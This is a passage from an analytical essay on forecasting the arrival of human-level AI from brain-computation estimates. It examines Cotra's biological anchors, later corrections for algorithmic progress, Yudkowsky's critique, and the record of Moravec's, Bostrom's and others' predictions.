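Cotra took her estimate of the brain's speed from Joseph Carlsmith's review. Carlsmith's main calculation multiplies 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 signals a second and by 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, given the right software. Cotra used about 10^15 as her central figure, then added a factor of ten because she expected AI to use computation less efficiently than a brain does. Like Bostrom's two estimates, hers is a measure of computation per second, and it falls between them.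 Bostrom's hardware calculation was nearly finished at this point, but Cotra still had to work out how much computation training would take.

Suppose that a finished system needs 10^16 operations to process what a person takes in during one second. Fugaku, the fastest supercomputer of 2020, could run about 40 copies of it at human speed. To train the system, however, developers must give it an enormous number of examples and adjust its connections as it goes. Larger networks need more examples. If this one needs 3×10^14 of them, each equivalent to 30 seconds of human experience, then training takes about:

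10^16 FLOP per second × 30 seconds × 3×10^14 examples ≈ 10^32 FLOP

Fugaku would need nearly eight million years for this, and Colossus about 16,000. A laboratory can therefore own hardware that is fast enough to run a brain-sized system but far too slow to produce one in a practical amount of time.

Moravec's factory computers show that he understood the distinction in 1998, but he did not work out how much computation the training would take. A machine 1,000 times as fast as his 10^14-ops brain would perform about 3×10^24 operations in a year. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used over 100 times as many, about 5×10^26 FLOP, to train Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch knew of.

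Nobody knows how much computation training a human-level system would take, so Cotra compared it with several quantities from biology. Epoch AI summarised these "biological anchors" in 2022, with her feedback:

| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median requirement with 2020 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Like a person growing up, from birth to age 32 | 10^28 FLOP |
| Neural network, short horizon | Each example lasts seconds or minutes | 10^32 FLOP |
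| Genome | As many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 FLOP |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Each example lasts from about 17 minutes to 12 days | 3×10^34 FLOP |
| Neural network, long horizon | Each example lasts from about 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 FLOP |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 FLOP |

The horizon is the amount of experience a system needs to show whether a change has made it better or worse. Feedback is immediate for a system that predicts the next word, but might take years for one that runs a company. Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in her forecast.

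The evolution anchor assumes that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm. The lifetime anchor is the most optimistic. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for 32 years performs about 10^24 FLOP, but Cotra raised the figure because she expected machines to learn much less efficiently than children. She gave this anchor a weight of 5%. She gave the three neural-network anchors a combined 65% and the evolution and genome anchors 10% each, and kept the last 10% for the possibility that all of these figures were too low.

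She then estimated when someone could afford the training. She expected spending on the largest training runs to rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold, and better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years. Together, spending, price and algorithmic progress determine the growth of effective compute, which is the computation used multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a reference year.

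Cotra's calculation gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision, and in August 2022 moved it to 2040.

Davidson kept Cotra's approach to the training requirement but let AI speed up research before it could perform every cognitive task. In the abstract of his report for Open Philanthropy, he estimates that AI able to perform all cognitive tasks needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to perform 20% of them, weighted by economic value. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he expected this step to take about three years and significantly superhuman AI to follow less than a year later. His model is a more explicit version of the feedback loop that Bostrom described without figures in 1998.

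### Why Cotra's date now looks too late

In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He found that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but according to Epoch AI's data it grew 10.7-fold a year. Over six years that difference compounds to a factor of about 700.

Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of computation were close. She left out the growing length of training runs, but physical computation still grew only somewhat faster than she expected, at 3.6-fold a year instead of about 2.8-fold. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, which ran at about threefold a year instead of 1.3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, this accounts for about three-quarters of the total error.

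The forecast date depends heavily on the growth rate. OpenAI used about 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, and Cotra's medium-horizon anchor is 3×10^11 times as much. Effective compute would reach that anchor in about 2041 if it grew 3.6-fold a year, and in about 2031 if it grew 10.7-fold. Making the anchor 1,000 times larger would add only about five years at the slower rate and three at the faster one. Cotra's published median was later than 2041 because she expected growth to slow after 2025 and gave weight to some much higher anchors.

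Cotra warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component of her model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image-recognition networks published between 2012 and 2019. By the end of that period, it took 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. The computation needed had halved every 16 months, or improved about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a goal that nobody has reached and may have to solve several separate problems on the way. Her estimate of the rate of progress would have been far too low even without this adjustment, which lowered it further.

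Alexander blames the choice of task, because by 2019 matching AlexNet was easy and researchers had already found most of the simple improvements, whereas many remained to be found in frontier AI. Scale is another likely reason. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little or not at all in small training runs and much more in large ones, so experiments on small networks can miss most of the benefit.

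*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) fits this explanation, because it covers only small language models, each trained with up to 10^19 FLOP. Patel and Han found that from 2019 to 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better network designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or about 1.9 times as efficient each year. That is close to the AlexNet result and well below the estimates for frontier systems, although Patel and Han also left out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training by reward.

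Measurements at the frontier vary widely. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* puts the improvement from new training techniques and better data at threefold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrive at about sixfold. They combined 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and modelled each score as:

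capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much capability increases with extra computation, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family differ in size but share their methods and data. For leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Dividing this by the average k of 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a factor of roughly 6 a year.

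The sixfold figure is uncertain. The first two Llama families imply fivefold and fourfold progress, but the third implies twentyfold, which Ho and colleagues themselves distrust. They also assume that algorithmic gains are the same at every scale, which Davidson's argument contradicts. Still, the full range runs from 1 to 50, and almost all of it lies above Cotra's 1.3.

Anthropic's figures also suggest that algorithms have mattered more than Cotra expected. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has data that outsiders lack, and he writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 a year earlier.

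Some of the gains come from reinforcement learning, a stage of training that Cotra's main source did not cover. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Kaplan uses these models to show how much reinforcement learning can add.

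Alexander concludes that Cotra's anchors were reasonable and that one badly estimated growth rate caused most of the error. As evidence, he cites a 2025 report card on Davidson's model by John Crox, who reran it with Epoch AI's numbers and got a date of 2030. But the model gave a date around 2030 only after Crox made two changes. The faster growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox also assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowered the training requirement from 10^36 to 2×10^32 FLOP.

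The training figures for 2026 also suggest her main anchors were too high. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year since 2020, 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7×10^28 FLOP at 2020 efficiency. At the sixfold rate, it is equivalent to about 5×10^30. Both figures are above the lifetime anchor, and AI has not yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so Cotra was right to give that anchor little weight. But both are thousands of times smaller than her medium-horizon anchor. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, it will probably have needed a small fraction of the computation that Cotra thought most likely.

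## Can estimates of the brain's computing power date the arrival of AI?

Moravec, Kurzweil, Bostrom and Cotra all started from estimates of the brain's computing power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has written about AI since the 1990s, thinks this was their mistake. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues with imagined versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy and tells both to discard the estimate rather than correct it.

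### What the builders know

Yudkowsky argues that the computing power AI needs depends on how much its builders know. People who knew almost nothing about minds might have to rerun evolution on a computer, while people who understood them completely might manage with a home computer from 1995. As knowledge grows, the requirement falls, and AI arrives when the rising supply of computing power meets it. Forecasters have a good graph of the supply, but they have no graph of knowledge and don't know how much computing power a given level of knowledge would require, so they can't tell when supply will meet the requirement.

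He illustrates this with a joke he calls Moore's Law of Mad Science, which says that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if this were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end without knowing the current minimum.

Yudkowsky thinks we can't work out how much computation AI needs from the brain, because the brain shows only what evolution needed, using methods very unlike an engineer's. Neurons usually fire no more than about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do an enormous number of things at once, while a chip can do a billion things one after another in a second. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse isn't generally true. Yudkowsky also estimates that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. He is therefore confident that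 a good enough designer could match a human mind with less computation than a brain uses, though a worse designer might need far more.

Yudkowsky's clearest example is energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy differently. They also use computation differently, and Yudkowsky thinks people take the computing comparison seriously only because they know less about it.

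In the essay, the imagined Moravec replies that his estimate doesn't have to be very accurate, because even a thousandfold error shifts the forecast by only ten years of Moore's law. Bostrom could make the same argument, since such an error would shift his forecast by ten to fifteen years, depending on which of his two doubling times is used. The argument is a good defence against miscounting synapses, but it doesn't cover leaving out a whole quantity, as both of them did with the computation needed for training.

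Bostrom can answer Yudkowsky's argument better than Moravec can. He expected engineers to copy the brain's basic principles, and a machine built that way would use computation roughly as a brain does, so the brain's figure would be the right one to use. He also estimated separately, as 2012, when the necessary knowledge would be available. But AI developers took a different route, so neither the figure nor the date had much connection to what they went on to build. Yudkowsky's argument also counts against the low end of Bostrom's range. Bostrom thought that extreme optimisation might reduce the requirement further, but that the first such machines would probably need at least 10^14 ops.

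Bostrom and Yudkowsky also read the early history of AI in opposite ways. Bostrom blamed the early failures on weak hardware, and repeated in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* that the machines of the 1960s and 1970s had less processing power than a cockroach. Yudkowsky replied that if engineers could easily turn brain-sized hardware into brain-like ability, the supercomputers of 1988 should have come closer to the vision and agility of a spider. Neither compares a particular machine with a particular animal on the same task, so this history does little to settle their disagreement.

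### Computing power or ideas

The researcher Carl Shulman defended hardware-based forecasting in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. He wrote that computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour that goes into AI has grown by only a few. He argued that hardware explains more of the progress under plausible ways of dividing the credit between them. He would use computing power, labour and time together in a forecast, but focus most on computing power because it has changed the most.

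Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, objected that a constant number of researchers still produces a steady flow of new ideas, so slow growth in research labour doesn't show that ideas matter little. She asked whether the search method behind classic chess programs could match AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, with any reasonable amount of extra computing power, or whether chatbots like ELIZA, from the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3 at any scale. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Cotra's assumption that better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years. He argues that if this fully described algorithmic progress, the methods of 2006 and about 50 times more computing power should have been enough to reproduce anything deep learning could do in 2021.

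Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested that extra computation improves every method within some range, beyond which the gains fade. New methods mainly extend that range, so progress can follow computing power fairly smoothly even though no single method would have sustained it throughout. Kosoy thought this might justify treating the estimate of the brain's computing power as an upper limit. But current methods could still stop improving before they reach human level, and their successors might need a very different amount of computation.

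Shulman's evidence included a chess experiment commissioned by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher. It compared Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8, a much newer program. With the newer software, a team could have won in 1995 on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget. With modern hardware and the old software, it would have needed well under a thousandth. Hardware therefore contributed more than software to reaching the 1995 standard. But for the 2015 standard, Christiano found that software looks far more important, because nobody can scale the old programs up that far.

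The 2015 comparison seems more relevant to dating human-level AI, which is by definition beyond what older methods achieved. Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's estimate for the brain in 2005, but running the AI programs of 1998 on it would not have produced anything close to a human mind. The recent estimates of algorithmic progress, at threefold to sixfold a year, also suggest that ideas have improved about as fast as hardware, or faster. Some of those ideas help only in very large training runs, though, so their benefits are partly due to hardware.

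Shulman's advice has worked much better since 2020, when developers already had a method that kept improving with more computation. Yudkowsky had said that anyone who could really date AI's arrival should also be able to make bold predictions about the near future. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025) gives Cotra's spending forecast as an example. Her 2020 report predicted billion-dollar training runs by 2025, which turned out to be close. In 2022, a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $300 million in 2050.

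Yudkowsky guessed that GPT-style networks would stop improving at about the level expected of GPT-4. Today's models are far beyond that, but they also rely on reinforcement learning, so they are not quite what he had in mind. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not appeared. But he credits Yudkowsky with seeing that 2050 was too late an estimate, because either deep learning would succeed sooner or researchers would look for something better.

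### What Moravec predicted in 1988

Yudkowsky subtitled the essay "The Trick That Never Works", and Moravec is his main example of failure. In the essay, Moravec announces in 1988 that strong AI will arrive in about 2010. But in his book, Moravec gave that date only for the hardware. He predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would have enough power for a humanlike machine by then if computers kept improving at the same rate.

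Christiano quoted Moravec's sentence in the comments and called Yudkowsky's reading uncharitable. He took the surrounding text to mean that AI would transform the world between 2010 and 2030, with broad error bars. Daniel Kokotajlo skimmed the book and found a prediction that personal computers would have human-equivalent computing power in 40 years, or by 2028. Moravec also seemed to expect machines to surpass people in every important way within 50 years, or by 2038, and Kokotajlo found no earlier date for this.

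The writer Gwern Branwen made a similar correction about Moravec's 1998 paper, which predicted only when the hardware would become cheap. Branwen read this as the point when serious research could start, with AI following after an unstated delay. Yudkowsky answered that by 1998 Moravec might have been updating an argument that already looked less likely. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the 1988 book forecast strong AI for 2010.

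The record is therefore much shorter than "never works" suggests. Moravec's date for the hardware has passed, and Yudkowsky agrees that it was about right. Moravec's dates for machines that match or surpass people are still in the future, as is Bostrom's. Brain-level hardware did not produce human-level AI when it arrived, but Bostrom had not said it would without the right software.

### Always thirty years away

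Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, is that any forecast will put strong AI thirty years after the date of the forecast. It reflects a suspicion that forecasters choose a date that sounds reasonable and then find numbers to support it. Yudkowsky points out that Cotra's median forecast in 2020 was 2050.

Bostrom's forecast allows too many readings to test the law. His date of 2033 appears to fit, since it was 35 years away in 1998, but it was the end of his window. The midpoint of "the first third of the century" is about 2017, only 19 years ahead. In 2008 he thought superintelligence by 2033 was less likely than not, so by then his even-odds date was more than 25 years away and could have been thirty years away or a hundred.

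A better test is whether forecasters keep pushing their dates back. Moravec's date for a cheap brain-equivalent machine hardly moved between 1988 and 1998, Kurzweil has stuck with 2029, and Cotra moved her median earlier. Tying a forecast to a hardware trend seems to stop forecasters from pushing the date back, whether or not the date is right.

Some evidence suggests that AI predictions in general follow a pattern. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI, in *How We're Predicting AI*. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range. The dates often differed by fifty years, but 34 of the 95 were between 16 and 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Another popular theory, that people predict AI for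 around the end of their own lives, did badly, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, with "expert authority" as one of eight possible entries. Moravec and Kurzweil appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups, and Bostrom, a philosopher, was counted as an AI expert. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post of the same title. He still saw other reasons to distrust the experts. He argued that they disagree widely, that many of their predicted dates have already passed, and that people seldom become good at this kind of task.

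The predictions still clustered after the correction. Armstrong sorted them again for Grace and found that 36% put the arrival of AI 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54% among researchers working specifically on human-level AI, 27% among other AI researchers and 47% among futurists. He called the data "incredibly sparse".

Grace's research group, AI Impacts, also tested an edited version of the dataset for changes over time. *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports that the median prediction put AI 30 years away, the same as Platt's number, and that the correlation between a prediction's date and the years it left until AI was only 0.13. But most of the predictions came from the last decade or two, which is too short a period to show that AI always stays 30 years away. All six predictions from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away.

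Selection bias is probably a bigger problem than Platt's law. According to AI Impacts' *AI Timelines*, experts who make public predictions tend to be optimists, which makes their dates too early, apparently by decades. Bostrom's 1998 paper has a similar bias by design, since he set out only the case for early superintelligence.

### Hidden assumptions and published caveats

Armstrong and Sotala cite Bostrom's paper as an example of a "Moore's law hence AI" argument. They distinguish "grind", steady work that people can schedule fairly well, from insight, which people can't. Their example of insight is solving the Riemann hypothesis, since mathematicians seldom try to predict when such problems will be solved. An argument from Moore's law assumes that building AI is pure grind, and they accept it only if the forecaster has shown that no new insights are needed.

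This is a little unfair to Bostrom, who did argue that few insights remained, although he could only guess how long they would take.

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist similarly argued that Cotra's complicated model added little to the assumption that Moore's law continues. If it continues for long enough, computers will eventually be able to do anything, even simulate all of evolution. Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that this is one background assumption among many, like assuming that no meteor hits the Earth, and that the model is still useful for calculating a date. The meteor comparison is too generous to Cotra, because her date depends on how fast computation gets cheaper. But higher spending has contributed more to recent growth in compute than cheaper chips have, so her model relied on Moore's law less than Nostalgebraist thought. Alexander also conceded Nostalgebraist's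 more general point that a complicated model can depend on one or two poorly researched numbers. In Cotra's case, the number was algorithmic progress.

The charge fits Bostrom's hardware dates better, since he derived them only from an estimate of the brain's computing power and a doubling time. To his credit, he showed how he derived them and warned readers not to rely on the trend after about 2012.

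Alexander's review also revived the question of whether Cotra should have published a date. One person replied in 2026 that an estimate with so many caveats may be useful in private but is a mistake to publish. The same person had once described possible paths for the market for carbon fibre in cars instead of forecasting it, because reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart. Yudkowsky had complained in 2021 that pages of alternative calculations give a number more authority, even when the caveats should have persuaded its author to abandon it. In his 2025 post he wrote that such estimates had controlled Open Philanthropy's funding, and asked for evidence to the contrary. Several people replied that much of its funding for AI safety had been aimed at earlier dates.

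A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* defended Cotra's approach to predicting timelines as bad but better than all the others. In reply to the 20-watt example, the commenter said that in the few cases where people have compared natural and artificial devices on suitable measures, the performance gap seemed roughly similar across fields. If that held generally, the brain would be some guide to what engineers need. The commenter admitted that the evidence was thin, an eight-page document, and that it was unclear which measures to use. But people have to decide what to fund, and doing nothing is also a decision. I find this more convincing than the case for making no forecast, provided that the uncertainty appears in the forecast itself as well as in the text around it. Cotra's forecast included too little uncertainty. As Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed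 out, she used single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress, and her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median.

Bostrom's range has the same weakness. His hardware dates make no allowance for a different route to AI or for the computation needed for training, so Yudkowsky's objection applies to the whole range. His verbal hedges express more uncertainty, and together they come close to the "I don't know" that Yudkowsky recommends. But hedges are easily left out when a forecast is cited, and Armstrong and Sotala mentioned none of them when they cited the paper in 2012, four years after Bostrom's last postscript.
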